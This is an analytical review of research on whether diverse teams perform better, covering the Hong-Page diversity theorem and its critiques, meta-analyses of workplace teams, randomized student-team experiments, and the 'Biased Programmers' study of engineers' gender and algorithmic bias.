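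Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each given a random value between 0 and 100. A solver was a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward by one of those steps whenever it led to a higher value. With steps of up to 12, teams of ten random solvers reached an average value of 94.53, compared with 92.56 for teams of the ten best solvers.

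In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can satisfy the second assumption by moving back and forth between them without improving anything. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this, but she argued that the corrected theorem is trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that all the solvers together succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails.

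She also objected that the theorem requires multiple copies of the same solver. Her example has six solvers. Fifty draws from these six will very probably include all of them, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will be fifty copies of one solver. An employer can't hire the same applicant fifty times, and fifty real people would not all get stuck in the same place.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. When she built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. However, that measure compares step lengths position by position. It treats the solvers (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) as completely different, although they use the same three steps and so get stuck in the same places. Both are among the ten best solvers Thompson lists for one run. Those ten have only 10 different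 step lengths between them, while the ten random solvers she lists as a sample have 19. A team with more steps to try has fewer places to get stuck, so diversity, measured by the number of different step lengths, does look like the explanation.

*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends that interpretation and calls for measuring diversity more carefully. Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds value in her discussion of randomisation.

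A more serious problem is that "ability" in the simulation is mostly luck. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. But because the values were random, a solver who did best on one problem had no particular advantage on the next. The researchers then made the problems smoother, so that solutions close to a good one also tended to be good, and some solvers did well on one problem after another, as experts do. In the published version, teams of the best performers narrowly overtook random teams once the problems were moderately smooth (0.760 to 0.756 in one comparison). Random teams regained the lead when solvers could draw on a wider range of steps, and under one way of working together, teams that mixed experts with others did best.

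So the result depends on the problem, and nobody has shown which kind of problem AI development resembles. Adjusting a setting that controls training may be a fairly smooth problem, but choosing what a model should predict probably isn't. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back, because its assumptions can't all hold. The theorem requires someone who can move from the worse option to the better one, but that person would always find the best solution, and the theorem also requires a problem difficult enough that nobody always does.

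Later assessments are mostly critical. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which includes a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) finds that ability clearly outweighs diversity under assumptions its author considers more realistic. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases but thinks it contains a useful idea, which he calls baton-passing, where one person can continue from where another got stuck. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than "diversity trumps ability". It supports including people with different methods in a team, but not disregarding their ability.

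### The best mix, and why teams may not reach it

When a team averages its members' forecasts, the best mix of people depends on the team's size. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, considered different types of forecasters, with errors more similar within a type than between types. In a small team, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large team, the type whose members make the least similar errors should dominate, even if they are individually less accurate.

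Suppose forecasters of type A have an error variance of 100 and those of type B have 200. The covariance, which measures how much two people's errors vary together, is 60 for two As, 40 for two Bs and 20 for an A and a B. The best team of three has two As and one B, with an error variance of 66.7. Two Bs and one A would have a variance of 73.3, as would three As. In a very large team, individual errors average out and only the shared errors remain, so the best mix is one-third A and two-thirds B, with a variance of 33.3. An even split would do almost as well, at 35, but a team of only As would have a variance of 60.

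Even if a team knows that a different kind of member would make it more accurate, it may not want one. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics*, modelled a team that likes both accuracy and agreement. It contains two types of people, who base their predictions on different information. Candidates arrive one at a time, and the team accepts a candidate only if this lowers its total cost:

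cost = λ × disagreement among members + (1 − λ) × the team's prediction error

If λ = 0, the team cares only about accuracy and always reaches the best mix of types. Under simple averaging, each type's share of that mix is inversely proportional to its squared error. For example, if type A's squared error is twice type B's, the best mix has two Bs for every A.

Heidari and colleagues found that even a slight preference for agreement can stop a team before it reaches the most accurate mix, and that this can happen with any λ between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, disagreement has only 2.5% of the weight. Teams that start fairly mixed move towards the best composition, though some stop partway. Teams that start with very few members of one type move away from it, because the majority can reduce its discomfort by hiring more people like itself and weakening the minority's influence. That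 example gives the majority a more than proportional say and uses a penalty for disagreement that grows with team size, so a manager might avoid the problem by starting with a more mixed team or by giving everyone's prediction equal weight.

This could explain why uniform teams persist even where diversity would help. However, the explanation comes from a model, not from observing real teams, and the model assumes that the two types have complementary information. Heidari and colleagues warn that their work doesn't directly apply to demographic diversity.

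### A competition that combined 46 teams' models

Some evidence on combining people's work comes from a competition in a university course on algorithmic fairness, described in *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024). In it, 139 students in 46 teams (the paper also gives 45) predicted people's incomes from US census survey data. Each team could submit a model and describe the group of people for whom they expected it to outperform the existing shared model. If the improvement was large enough on data the students hadn't seen, the platform used the new model for that group. If the change made predictions worse for a group that an earlier submission had helped, the platform restored that group's earlier predictions.

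The shared model had a squared error of 17,010.49, about 0.01% lower than the best single team's 17,012.32. Only 11 teams got any changes accepted into the shared model, which suggests that most teams found little that the others had missed. The course had taught all the students to think about discrimination, and their ideas about where to look also overlapped. When they used sex to define a group, they chose women 96% of the time.

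The best teams' models had similar overall errors but made noticeably different predictions for many people. The diversity prediction theorem implies that averaging their predictions would have produced a smaller squared error than the models' average squared error. But the platform chose one model's prediction for each person instead of averaging, so the competition didn't test how much the teams' differences could reduce error. Globus-Harris and colleagues also didn't compare teams by their members' gender, ethnicity or discipline. They ran only one competition and say they can't draw statistical conclusions from it.

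### Do demographic differences bring different errors?

Gender, ethnicity and age do not appear in the mathematics. These results support demographic diversity only if people from different demographic groups have less correlated errors, or more different biases, than people from the same group. Page thinks this is often true, but researchers have to test it for each kind of task. He and Hong also cautioned that their model leaves out the conflict and distrust common in groups with diverse identities.

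Some evidence suggests that similar people make similar errors. *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* reports that, among 602 twins who made numerical judgments, pairs of unrelated people were more accurate than pairs of twins. The cause could be upbringing, since twins usually share a home and a school as well as genes. Twins are also far more alike than two colleagues who merely have the same gender or ethnicity.

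For such broader categories, the benefit seems to be small. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett, 2018) used simulations and surveys to compare small crowds. It found that a socially diverse crowd can do better only if people's social identity predicts their judgments and the effect is at least moderately large. The formula for bias shows that the direction of each group's error matters too. If men guess 10 too high on average and women 6 too high, a mixed crowd will still guess too high. The University of Michigan's summary of the study, *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), reports that diverse groups typically have little advantage in making predictions or estimates.

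These studies tested general judgments rather than the building of AI models. In an experiment with AI engineers, men's errors were correlated with one another. But adding a woman's model to a group of men's models would reduce error more than adding another man's equally accurate and equally biased model only if her errors were less correlated with the group's than his were.

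## Do diverse teams perform better in work of other kinds?

On average, diverse teams perform about as well as uniform ones, according to more than sixty years of research on company boards, research laboratories, public agencies and sports clubs. Results vary widely around that average, and researchers can explain only a little of the variation. Very little of this work concerns AI, but it gives a sensible starting expectation for AI teams.

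### 615 reports on teams at work

The largest summary is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many earlier studies. It is a registered report, meaning its plan was accepted before the researchers began collecting data, so they had less room to pick methods that suited the results.

The researchers searched in 13 languages, asked 579 authors for further work, and used machine-learning software to help screen about 50,000 different reports. To qualify, a study had to measure both how well its teams performed and how diverse they actually were, rather than how diverse their members thought they were. Typical team size had to be between 3 and 25. Studies of students counted only if the students did something like running a company. The 615 reports that qualified contained 2,638 correlations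 between a type of diversity and a measure of performance.

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. Here it is positive if more diverse teams tend to perform better, negative if they tend to perform worse, and 0 if performance neither rises nor falls steadily with diversity.

| Kind of diversity | Average r | 95% confidence interval | Range for 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
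| Cognitive | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | −0.150 to 0.233 |
| All kinds | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 | −0.167 to 0.215 |

The confidence interval shows how precise the estimated average is, and the last column shows how much the correlation varies between settings. Wallrich and colleagues adjusted for unreliable measurement where they could, so noisy questionnaires are probably not the main reason the averages are small.

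### How small is a correlation of 0.1?

Squaring r gives the share of the variance in performance that is associated with diversity. If r = 0.1, that share is 1%, and the other 99% is associated with other factors, such as skill, money, leadership and luck. The share is about 0.02% for demographic diversity and about 0.18% for job-related diversity.

If you picked two teams at random and bet that the more diverse one performs better, you would win about 53% of the time when r = 0.1, assuming diversity and performance both follow a bell curve. With the average correlations in the table, you would win 51.3% of the time for job-related diversity and 50.4% for demographic diversity.

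All the averages in the table differ significantly from zero, but with this much data even a trivial correlation would. Wallrich and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests to see whether the data could rule out a correlation large enough to matter, a threshold they had set in advance at 0.1. The tests ruled out an average that large, in either direction, for all three kinds of diversity (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers concede that the threshold may look arbitrary, and a company with thousands of teams might well care about a correlation of 0.05. The tests also ruled out an average of 0.05 for demographic and cognitive diversity, but not for job-related diversity.

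The averages for particular characteristics are just as small. Diversity in gender, nationality, degree subject, function and length of service had a detectable positive link with performance, but diversity in age, race or ethnicity, level of education and values did not. There was too little data on diversity in personality and intelligence to draw a conclusion. For gender, Wallrich and colleagues suspect that the link reflects better use of talent, because an organisation that recruits from an overlooked group may get more capable people. The benefit would then come from the women's ability rather than from mixing women and men.

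If anything, the published literature makes diversity look better than it is. Correlations between diversity and performance were stronger in papers designed to test that link than in papers that included diversity only as background information. Significant negative correlations for demographic diversity also seem to be underreported. The researchers estimate that only 32% of those they would expect had been published, with a wide margin of error (13% to 73%). They think this has a limited effect on their overall average, because most correlations in this field are not significant in either direction.

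### Where the link is stronger

The last column of the table suggests that the near-zero average hides, to some extent, large benefits in some settings and large losses in others. In the middle 80% of cases, the correlation for demographic diversity runs from about −0.18 to about 0.21. Knowing which teams are at each end would be more useful than knowing the average.

Theory says that diversity should help most when work is difficult or calls for new ideas. The evidence points that way, but weakly. For research and development teams the average correlation was 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams. For outcomes to do with creativity and innovation it was 0.056, compared with 0.020 for other outcomes. More complex work also went with a more positive link for cognitive and job-related diversity. None of this held for demographic diversity, and even the highest of these averages stayed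 below 0.1. (The measure of complexity was rough. It relied on the education or expertise that the work requires, which put professional sports teams in the top class.)

The link between diversity and performance was somewhat more positive for teams in countries with less hierarchical cultures. How long a team had existed and how closely its members had to work together made no clear difference. The link hasn't grown over time, although Wallrich and colleagues expected it to because prejudice has declined in many places and more organisations now try to manage diversity. None of the conditions they had planned to test explained as much as 5% of the variation between results.

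Some of the conditions that supporters of diversity consider most important couldn't be tested. Very few studies recorded whether members felt safe to speak up or whether the organisation valued diversity, and those that did always described a favourable climate, so there were no unfavourable ones for comparison. It remains possible that diversity helps noticeably in well-run teams and harms badly run ones, and this is hard to refute without such data.

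There are other reasons to apply these averages cautiously. Nearly half of the studies (48%) concerned management teams, mostly top management, whose performance is often measured by the profit of the whole company. Results from a board that meets every few weeks are weak evidence about engineers who share code every day. The data are also sparse on race and ethnicity, which feature heavily in debates about biased AI. Only 9% of the demographic measures concerned race or ethnicity, compared with 38% for gender and 35% for age.

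The correlations are also almost all observational. The researchers had planned a separate category for quasi-experimental studies, which estimate causes without random assignment, for example by comparing firms before and after a new law. They dropped it because the plain correlations in those studies are as open to confounding as any others. The few experiments mostly took place in artificial laboratory settings, though their results didn't differ significantly from those of the other studies.

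Wallrich and colleagues argue that the lack of a sizeable correlation is evidence against a strong effect, because a strong effect should produce one. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. If managers tend to give their most diverse teams the hardest projects, for example, a real benefit might not show up in the correlations. But it would be a coincidence if this happened to the same degree across many industries and countries.

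### Do benefits and costs cancel out?

Many researchers explain the small averages by saying that diversity has two effects that roughly cancel out: better information elaboration and more social categorisation.

This explanation can be tested by measuring what happens inside the team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that diversity has a correlation of 0.3 with information elaboration, which has an effect of 0.2 on performance. That path contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the path through social categorisation contributes −0.06, the total effect on performance is zero, but a researcher who measures the steps separately will still find that diverse teams exchange more information and split into camps more often.

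Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, looked for this pattern in 218 non-experimental studies. They combined the studies' correlations into one statistical model covering six kinds of diversity (gender, age, ethnicity, function, education and experience), the two processes, and both subjective and objective performance. They found almost no effect along either path. The only significant link between diversity and a process was weak and ran opposite to the theory's prediction, with ethnically diverse teams doing slightly less information elaboration. Differences in team type and in how long members had worked together did not explain the lack of support for the theory.

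In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues pooled 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They reached a different conclusion about the downsides of diversity, finding more social categorisation in demographically diverse teams. But they too found no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration.

The two analyses therefore disagree about whether diverse teams split into camps more, but neither finds the expected gain in information elaboration. The missing gain fits poorly with the experiments by Phillips and her colleagues, in which people prepared more carefully for a partner from another group. Measurement may explain part of the difference. Field studies usually rely on members' own ratings of how well they exchange information, and members of mixed groups can feel uncomfortable even when the group is doing well. The experimenters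 instead scored what people wrote. Another possibility is that the laboratory effect is real but fades in ordinary jobs, where people have known each other for months and have other things to do.

### Student companies in Amsterdam

Random assignment removes most of the problems with correlations, but organisations rarely let researchers choose who works with whom, though colleges sometimes do. For *The Impact of Gender Diversity on the Performance of Business Teams* (2013), Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag assigned 550 first-year business students in Amsterdam to 45 teams of about 12 in the 2008–2009 academic year. They fixed each team's share of women, then randomly chose the individual men and women within each field of study.

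Each team spent the year running a real company as a compulsory part of the course. The students sold shares at €20 each, chose a product, paid taxes and wound the company up in the summer. They had good reasons to try, since the project counted for a fifth of their grade average and a two-thirds majority could, with the professor's consent, dismiss a teammate. Annual reports from 43 teams gave these results:

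| Share of women | Teams | Average sales | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 23 | €698 | −€104 |
| 40% to 60% | 13 | €1,209 | €17 |
| Over 60% | 7 | €609 | −€116 |

The balanced teams sold far more than the male-dominated ones, but much of the gap comes from one company, which sold €4,209 worth of protective shields for iPhones. Without it, the average for balanced teams would be about €960, and their lead over the male-dominated teams would shrink by half. When Hoogendoorn and colleagues used methods that give less weight to outliers, their estimates also fell by about half but stayed positive. In one of these estimates, raising the share of women from 30% to 40% increased sales by €225. Some of their other estimates, especially for profit, were too imprecise to rule out chance.

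The researchers surveyed the students three times to find out why balance helped. They checked whether balanced teams had more complementary skills, learned more, monitored each other more closely, argued less, or had more friendships or a better atmosphere, and found no support for any of these explanations. Because the cause is unknown, it is harder to tell whether balance would also help in other kinds of work.

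Only seven teams with a large majority of women had sales figures, and all seven came from one field of study, business languages. They seem to have done no better than the balanced teams, so the mix may have mattered rather than the number of women, but seven teams are too few to be sure.

The researchers also randomised the teams' ethnic mix and reported the results separately. According to *Diversity in Teams* (Darova and Duchene, 2024), ethnic diversity also improved performance in these teams, although even the least diverse had at least 20% non-native members.

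Hoogendoorn and colleagues describe a study of about 16,000 teams in an online business game, in which all-female teams did worse than mixed or all-male ones. That study was hundreds of times larger than their own, but the players had chosen their teammates, so differences between teams may reflect who wanted to play with whom.

### More women, but less of a mix

An experiment at the London School of Economics suggests a different conclusion. *Do diverse teams work better?* (Contreras, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) describes two cohorts of around 180 master's students on a compulsory research course. The researchers randomly assigned students to teams of four within seminars of about 16. Each week, the teams worked on two policy problems and then defended their answers in the seminar.

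Students who weren't native English speakers were more likely to feel that others listened to them in teams with a higher share of women. In the larger seminars, a higher share of women was associated with a better chance of top marks for the dissertation and the whole degree, particularly among women who were native speakers. The article describes random assignment only for the teams of four, so the result for seminars may be less secure. It gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

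This is weak evidence for gender diversity because 80% of the students were women. A typical team of four would have three women and a man, and replacing the man with a woman raises the share of women to 100% but lowers Blau's index from 0.375 to 0. Adding women therefore usually made a team less mixed at the London School of Economics, whereas it usually made a team more mixed in Amsterdam, where most teams had more men than women. Both results support having more women on male-dominated teams, but only the Amsterdam result supports an even balance.

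The outcomes also differ, because Contreras and colleagues measured how individual students did in their own later work and whether they felt heard, rather than the quality of what the team produced.

### Creative and routine tasks

Darova and Duchene randomly assigned students in a large introductory economics course to homework groups of three or four. They scored each group by how often pairs of members differed in gender and in race or ethnicity. A second version of the score also included place of birth. In one year, 167 groups did open-ended tasks, such as inventing an exam question or analysing a current event. In another year, 163 groups explained the solutions to existing exam questions.

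More diverse groups got better marks on the creative tasks and worse marks on the routine ones. This matches the theory better than the meta-analysis does, because demographic diversity helped with creative work here. But the evidence is stronger for the loss on routine tasks, which was significant in the simplest analysis. The gain on creative tasks became significant only when the researchers allowed the effect to grow with the level of diversity. They also didn't randomise the type of task. The two classes were similar on most measures, but they were different people in different years, and their work may have been marked differently.

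Students in very uniform and very mixed groups also rated their teamwork higher than students in groups in between. Darova and Duchene attribute this to faultlines along which some groups can split. A group with two White and two East Asian students can divide into pairs, while a group of four students with different backgrounds has no obvious dividing line. A test for a straight-line relationship would miss this pattern. Wallrich and colleagues found that only 33 of the 534 English-language reports in their meta-analysis tested for a curve, and only one of those tested correctly for a turning point.

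### Letting an algorithm build the team

Organisations can make teams more diverse by assigning people to them or by influencing whom people choose as teammates. Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms*, compared these approaches in an experiment with 332 people in 83 teams of four. Each team had 30 minutes on a video call to design materials for recruiting volunteers to drive cancer patients to hospital. Ten marketing and communication students, who didn't know how the teams had formed, rated the materials for originality.

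The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of 30 to 50 people to different ways of forming teams. In some sessions, software assigned people to teams at random, and in others it made teams as diverse as possible in age, gender, race and skills. In the remaining sessions, people searched a list and invited each other. In some of these, the software quietly ranked candidates higher if they would make the team more diverse.

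By the researchers' count, reordering the list raised the share of invitations among the top five recommendations that went to someone of a different gender from 41% to 64%. Teams formed from the reordered list also produced more original work than teams formed by free choice.

However, greater diversity may not be the reason. On the combined score for visible differences, teams from the reordered list averaged 1.63 and freely chosen teams 1.51, a gap that could be due to chance. Teams the software built for diversity scored highest, at 2.13, but diversity criteria alone had no significant effect on originality and helped only when combined with choice. Members of the teams built for diversity also reported talking regularly with fewer teammates than members of random teams did. One participant wrote, "I really wanted to share my ideas but I didn't feel comfortable".

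The evidence is also weaker than it would be from 83 independent teams. With 386 people in sessions of 30 to 50, there can have been only about 8 to 12 sessions, or two or three for each way of forming teams. If one session attracted unusually creative people or had technical problems, that would have affected all its teams. The analysis of originality treats the teams as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

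### What carries over to AI teams

There is little reason to expect diversity to affect AI teams very differently from other teams on ordinary measures of performance, such as a model's overall accuracy or whether the team meets its deadline. AI development is a form of research and development, so 0.058 is a fair guess at the average correlation between diversity and performance. That figure comes mainly from job-related diversity, so the case for adding a nurse or a lawyer to a team of programmers is slightly better than the case for adding a programmer of another ethnicity. A study would need about 2,300 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. If a study of a few dozen AI teams reports a large effect, luck or a confound is a likely explanation.

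These results are much less informative about algorithmic bias, because they hardly ever measure harm to people outside the team. One of the Amsterdam companies sold a breath tester for people on a night out. Its sales counted towards the results, but the data would not have shown whether the device had told a drunk customer that he was fit to drive. Profits, grades and ratings of originality do not measure such harm either. Team diversity could therefore have a real effect on bias, or none, even if its average effect on performance is near zero.

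The background of a team's members may matter more for noticing harm than for raising sales, since some harms are obvious mainly to people who have experienced something similar. But the Amsterdam students had a reason to use whatever their teammates knew, because they lost money and marks when their company did badly. A team whose model fails people who are not its customers may never feel the consequences, so it may have less reason to act on what its members notice.

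## Do women and minority engineers write less biased models?

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), the main experiment on this question, found that women, members of ethnic minorities and people with little implicit bias did not write measurably less biased code than other engineers. About 400 machine-learning engineers did the same task with randomly varied data, instructions and rewards. Biased data caused most of the bias. Men's models tended to repeat one another's errors, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave more accurate predictions than averaging two men's.

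### The same job for 400 people

Each engineer had to write a program that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adults' skills. The engineers trained their models on one sample, then predicted the scores of 20,000 other people. These people had also taken the test, so the researchers could compare the engineers' 8.2 million predictions with real scores.

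About 80% of the engineers came from a university machine-learning bootcamp, which assigned the task as graded homework. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers online, though they had planned to hire 200. Bootcamp participants had an average of 1.2 years of work experience and freelancers had 3.9, and 31% of the bootcamp group had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. Across both groups, 71% of the engineers were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% were White, 15% were Indian and only about 5% were Black or Latino.

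The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

1. A training sample skewed against women.
2. A representative training sample.
3. The skewed sample, with a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The skewed sample and the reminder, with a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial as *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* and called the skewed sample a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Such a sample biases a model even if every score in it is correct. As an invented example, suppose women average 260 points on the test and men 270, but the sample omits many high-scoring women, so the women in it average only 240. A model trained on this sample will learn a gap of 30 points instead of 10 and underrate women by 20 points on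 average. More data collected in the same way would produce the same gap.

Within each condition, the researchers also randomly varied the students' incentives. Some students needed higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The researchers scored everyone's predictions on a representative group of people, so an engineer who corrected the skew could expect a better mark or bonus even if she didn't care about fairness.

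The researchers measured bias by comparing predictions with real scores and by giving each model pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. The two tests can give different results. If men with a certain background actually score 10 points higher than women with the same background, an accurate model will predict a 10-point gap between them and fail the second test. A model that never uses gender will pass that test, but it may still underrate women by marking down part-time work.

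### Data, effort and reminders

Engineers with representative data wrote less biased models, but they also worked more hours and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort. They explain that an hour of work achieves more when the data are good, so engineers put in more hours. This share is less certain than the total benefit, because the researchers randomised the data and the incentives but not the hours engineers worked.

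The finding that data caused most of the bias also depends on how biased the data were. Cowgill and colleagues decided how far to skew the sample, while the engineers differed only as much as people on a bootcamp or a freelance platform happen to differ. With a milder skew, the data would have explained less of the bias. The researchers also chose the data for their engineers, a decision that somebody in a company has to make. If a team trains a hiring model on past employees because that file is easy to get, an auditor will find biased data, but the cause is the team's decision to use them.

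The reminder made models more accurate, but mainly by reducing the scatter of their errors rather than their bias. Suppose a model underrates women by 10 points on average, and its errors scatter around that average with a variance of 300. Its mean squared error for women is 10² + 300 = 400. If reminding the engineer about bias lowers the variance to 200, the mean squared error falls to 300, but the model still underrates women by 10 points on average. A company that reminded its engineers and then checked only accuracy could wrongly conclude that its model had become fairer.

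Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most engineers didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The researchers randomised who received the guidance, not who understood it, and people who can follow a paper on sample correction may write better models anyway. Still, most engineers left the advice unused even though they had marks or money at stake. A company that relies on written guidance for responsible AI should expect the same, and would probably do better to build the correction into the software its engineers already use.

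### What the null result can rule out

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased models than men, or that minority engineers wrote less biased models than others. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link men with careers and women with family. Engineers who made this link less readily showed no advantage either. The researchers couldn't randomly assign these traits, so a difference in programming experience, for example, could have hidden a real advantage for women in spotting bias.

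The 8.2 million predictions also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each engineer wrote only one model and the comparison of women and men rests on about 400 data points. The four-page published summary gives no effect sizes (the full results are in Cowgill and colleagues' June 2020 manuscript), but the number of engineers gives a rough idea of how small an effect the experiment could detect.

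The table shows the smallest difference in average bias that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much bias varies from one engineer's model to another's. The calculation assumes 400 engineers split equally among four conditions, with no adjustment for other factors.

| Comparison | Engineers in each group | Detectable difference |
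|---|---|---|
| Representative and skewed data | 100 and 100 | 0.40 |
| Women and men, all conditions | 116 and 284 | 0.31 |
| Women and men, one condition | 29 and 71 | 0.62 |
| Black or Latino engineers and all others | 20 and 380 | 0.64 |

If women had an advantage of 0.31 standard deviations, a randomly chosen woman would write a less biased model than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time. The experiment detected the effect of the data and was more likely to detect an equally large advantage for women, so a large general advantage for women is unlikely. But it would probably have missed an advantage that led the woman to write the less biased model 55% of the time, and it can rule out very little about Black and Latino engineers.

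The experiment also gives weak evidence about the condition where an advantage was most likely to appear. Engineers who got the skewed sample without a reminder had to notice the problem themselves. If women are better at noticing it, the difference between women and men should be largest there, and a reminder should narrow the gap by telling everyone what to look for. Only about 29 women were in that condition, so the experiment could easily have missed even a fairly large gap.

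### Pairs who never worked together

The engineers in this experiment worked alone. Cowgill and colleagues formed "teams" afterward by averaging the predictions of two engineers' finished models, then compared the result with the real scores. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging their models removed less of the error. The researchers report that a woman's model was as predictive as a man's, but its errors were not correlated with his, so a mixed pair was more accurate.

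This is evidence that gender diversity can improve accuracy, not that it reduces algorithmic bias. Averaging two models doesn't remove a bias they share, and engineers in the same condition had data with the same skew.

The summary also leaves open whether mixing men and women matters in itself. It describes the correlation between two men's errors but not between two women's. If women's errors were also unrelated to one another, two women would do as well as a mixed pair, and the benefit would come from adding women rather than from the mix.

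The summary doesn't explain why men made similar errors. They may have preferred similar methods or discussed the homework with each other. The researchers adapted the design to deal with cheating and information passing between conditions, but such measures rarely stop all contact. The public part of the registration includes a planned comparison between men and other programmers but doesn't mention correlated errors, so the finding about correlated errors needs checking in new data.

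This may not hold for other tasks. De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett found that demographic diversity barely improves averaged judgments. In its summary of their study, the University of Michigan warns that people who expect social groups to think differently in such judgments may be stereotyping.

A company that wants models with different errors can measure how strongly two models' errors are correlated on test cases, instead of using its engineers' gender as a guide. It can then combine accurate models whose errors are only weakly correlated.

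### How far the main objection reaches

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object that the experiment left out most of the ways diversity could help. The engineers worked alone, so they couldn't share or question what others knew. The researchers had already chosen the goal, the measure of success (mean squared error) and the input variables, and had disguised the variables' names, so the engineers had little room to use their personal experience. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga conclude that the null result doesn't show that diversity has no benefits, and that it fits earlier evidence that the effects of diversity depend on the task.

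They are right about the missing discussion. The task suited female engineers well in one respect, because many of them have met the stereotype that women are bad at maths. But the disguised names are a serious limitation too, because a woman who suspected that the sample lacked women with high scores couldn't simply look up the gender column.

She could still have found a problem by comparing each column in the training sample with the same column for the 20,000 people whose scores she had to predict. If a column was split 70–30 in one and 50–50 in the other, the sample was skewed, whatever the column stood for. But this check requires statistical training, not experience of sexism, so a man could do it equally well.

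Another limitation is that the engineers didn't have to choose between fairness and their own interests. The researchers rewarded accuracy on a representative group, so every engineer had an incentive to correct the skew. Jakesch and colleagues found that women rate fairness slightly higher than men do, which could matter when fixing a bias means missing a launch date, but the experiment didn't test that kind of conflict.

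However, none of this supports the claim that women and minorities write fairer code because of who they are. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge that many real engineers also work on problems that others have defined, with little say in the design. The experiment is fairly good evidence that hiring more women into such jobs won't make a company's models much less biased if the same managers still choose the goals and data.

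The averaging result is also limited because the engineers didn't discuss their work. Two engineers who develop a model together may combine the best of both approaches, or one may persuade the other, leaving them with one person's errors. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

### The headline about white men

VentureBeat, a technology news site, first reported the study under a headline containing the words "white men are the worst", which still appear in the article's web address. The site then changed the headline and the text, explaining that it had misinterpreted the findings.

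Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that any demographic group wrote less biased code. Their result about correlated errors was about men in general. Of the engineers in the sample, 28% were White and 71% were men, so White men probably made up only about a fifth.

The corrected article says individuals were about equally biased. But it still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases", which confuses errors that cancel out when averaged with bias that remains. The article also suggests that women's lower confidence with computers may help explain the "gender disparity", although women's models were as predictive as men's.

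In November 2020, Klein reported in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, an article for an MIT research initiative, that "biased programmers" as well as biased data affected the outcomes. Klein attributed this to the way data, effort and incentives reinforce each other, which the researchers summarized as engineers working harder when they have better data. But an engineer who spends less time on a poor dataset isn't necessarily prejudiced.

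### Since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Cowgill's May 2026 CV lists the study only as a 2020 conference publication, not among papers under review or in progress (Cowgill, 2026).

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a related null result for people who used a biased model rather than building one. Participants made predictions about applicants with help from a model that was biased by gender. The researchers thought participants who weren't men might be more sensitive to bias against women. But participants' gender had almost no correlation with how fair they thought the model was (0.045) or how equally they treated female and male applicants (−0.058), and both figures could easily be due to chance.

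More recent work on developers relies on weaker evidence. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), a case study based on practitioners' accounts, lists limited diversity within a team, in professional and lived experience as well as demographics, as an indicator of bias. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) concludes that diversity "might help" to reduce algorithmic bias by bringing in people who question assumptions. Both describe plausible mechanisms, but neither repeats the comparison of finished models.

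At the leading AI laboratories, AI now writes most of the code and people mainly direct it. People can now give AI almost all of a job like the one these engineers did, fitting a model to a given table. An engineer's gender or ethnicity is therefore even less likely to affect the code. Averaging across gender may also help less, since a man and a woman who give the same job to the same AI system may get programs with the same errors. Some difference could remain if they word their requests differently or check different things.

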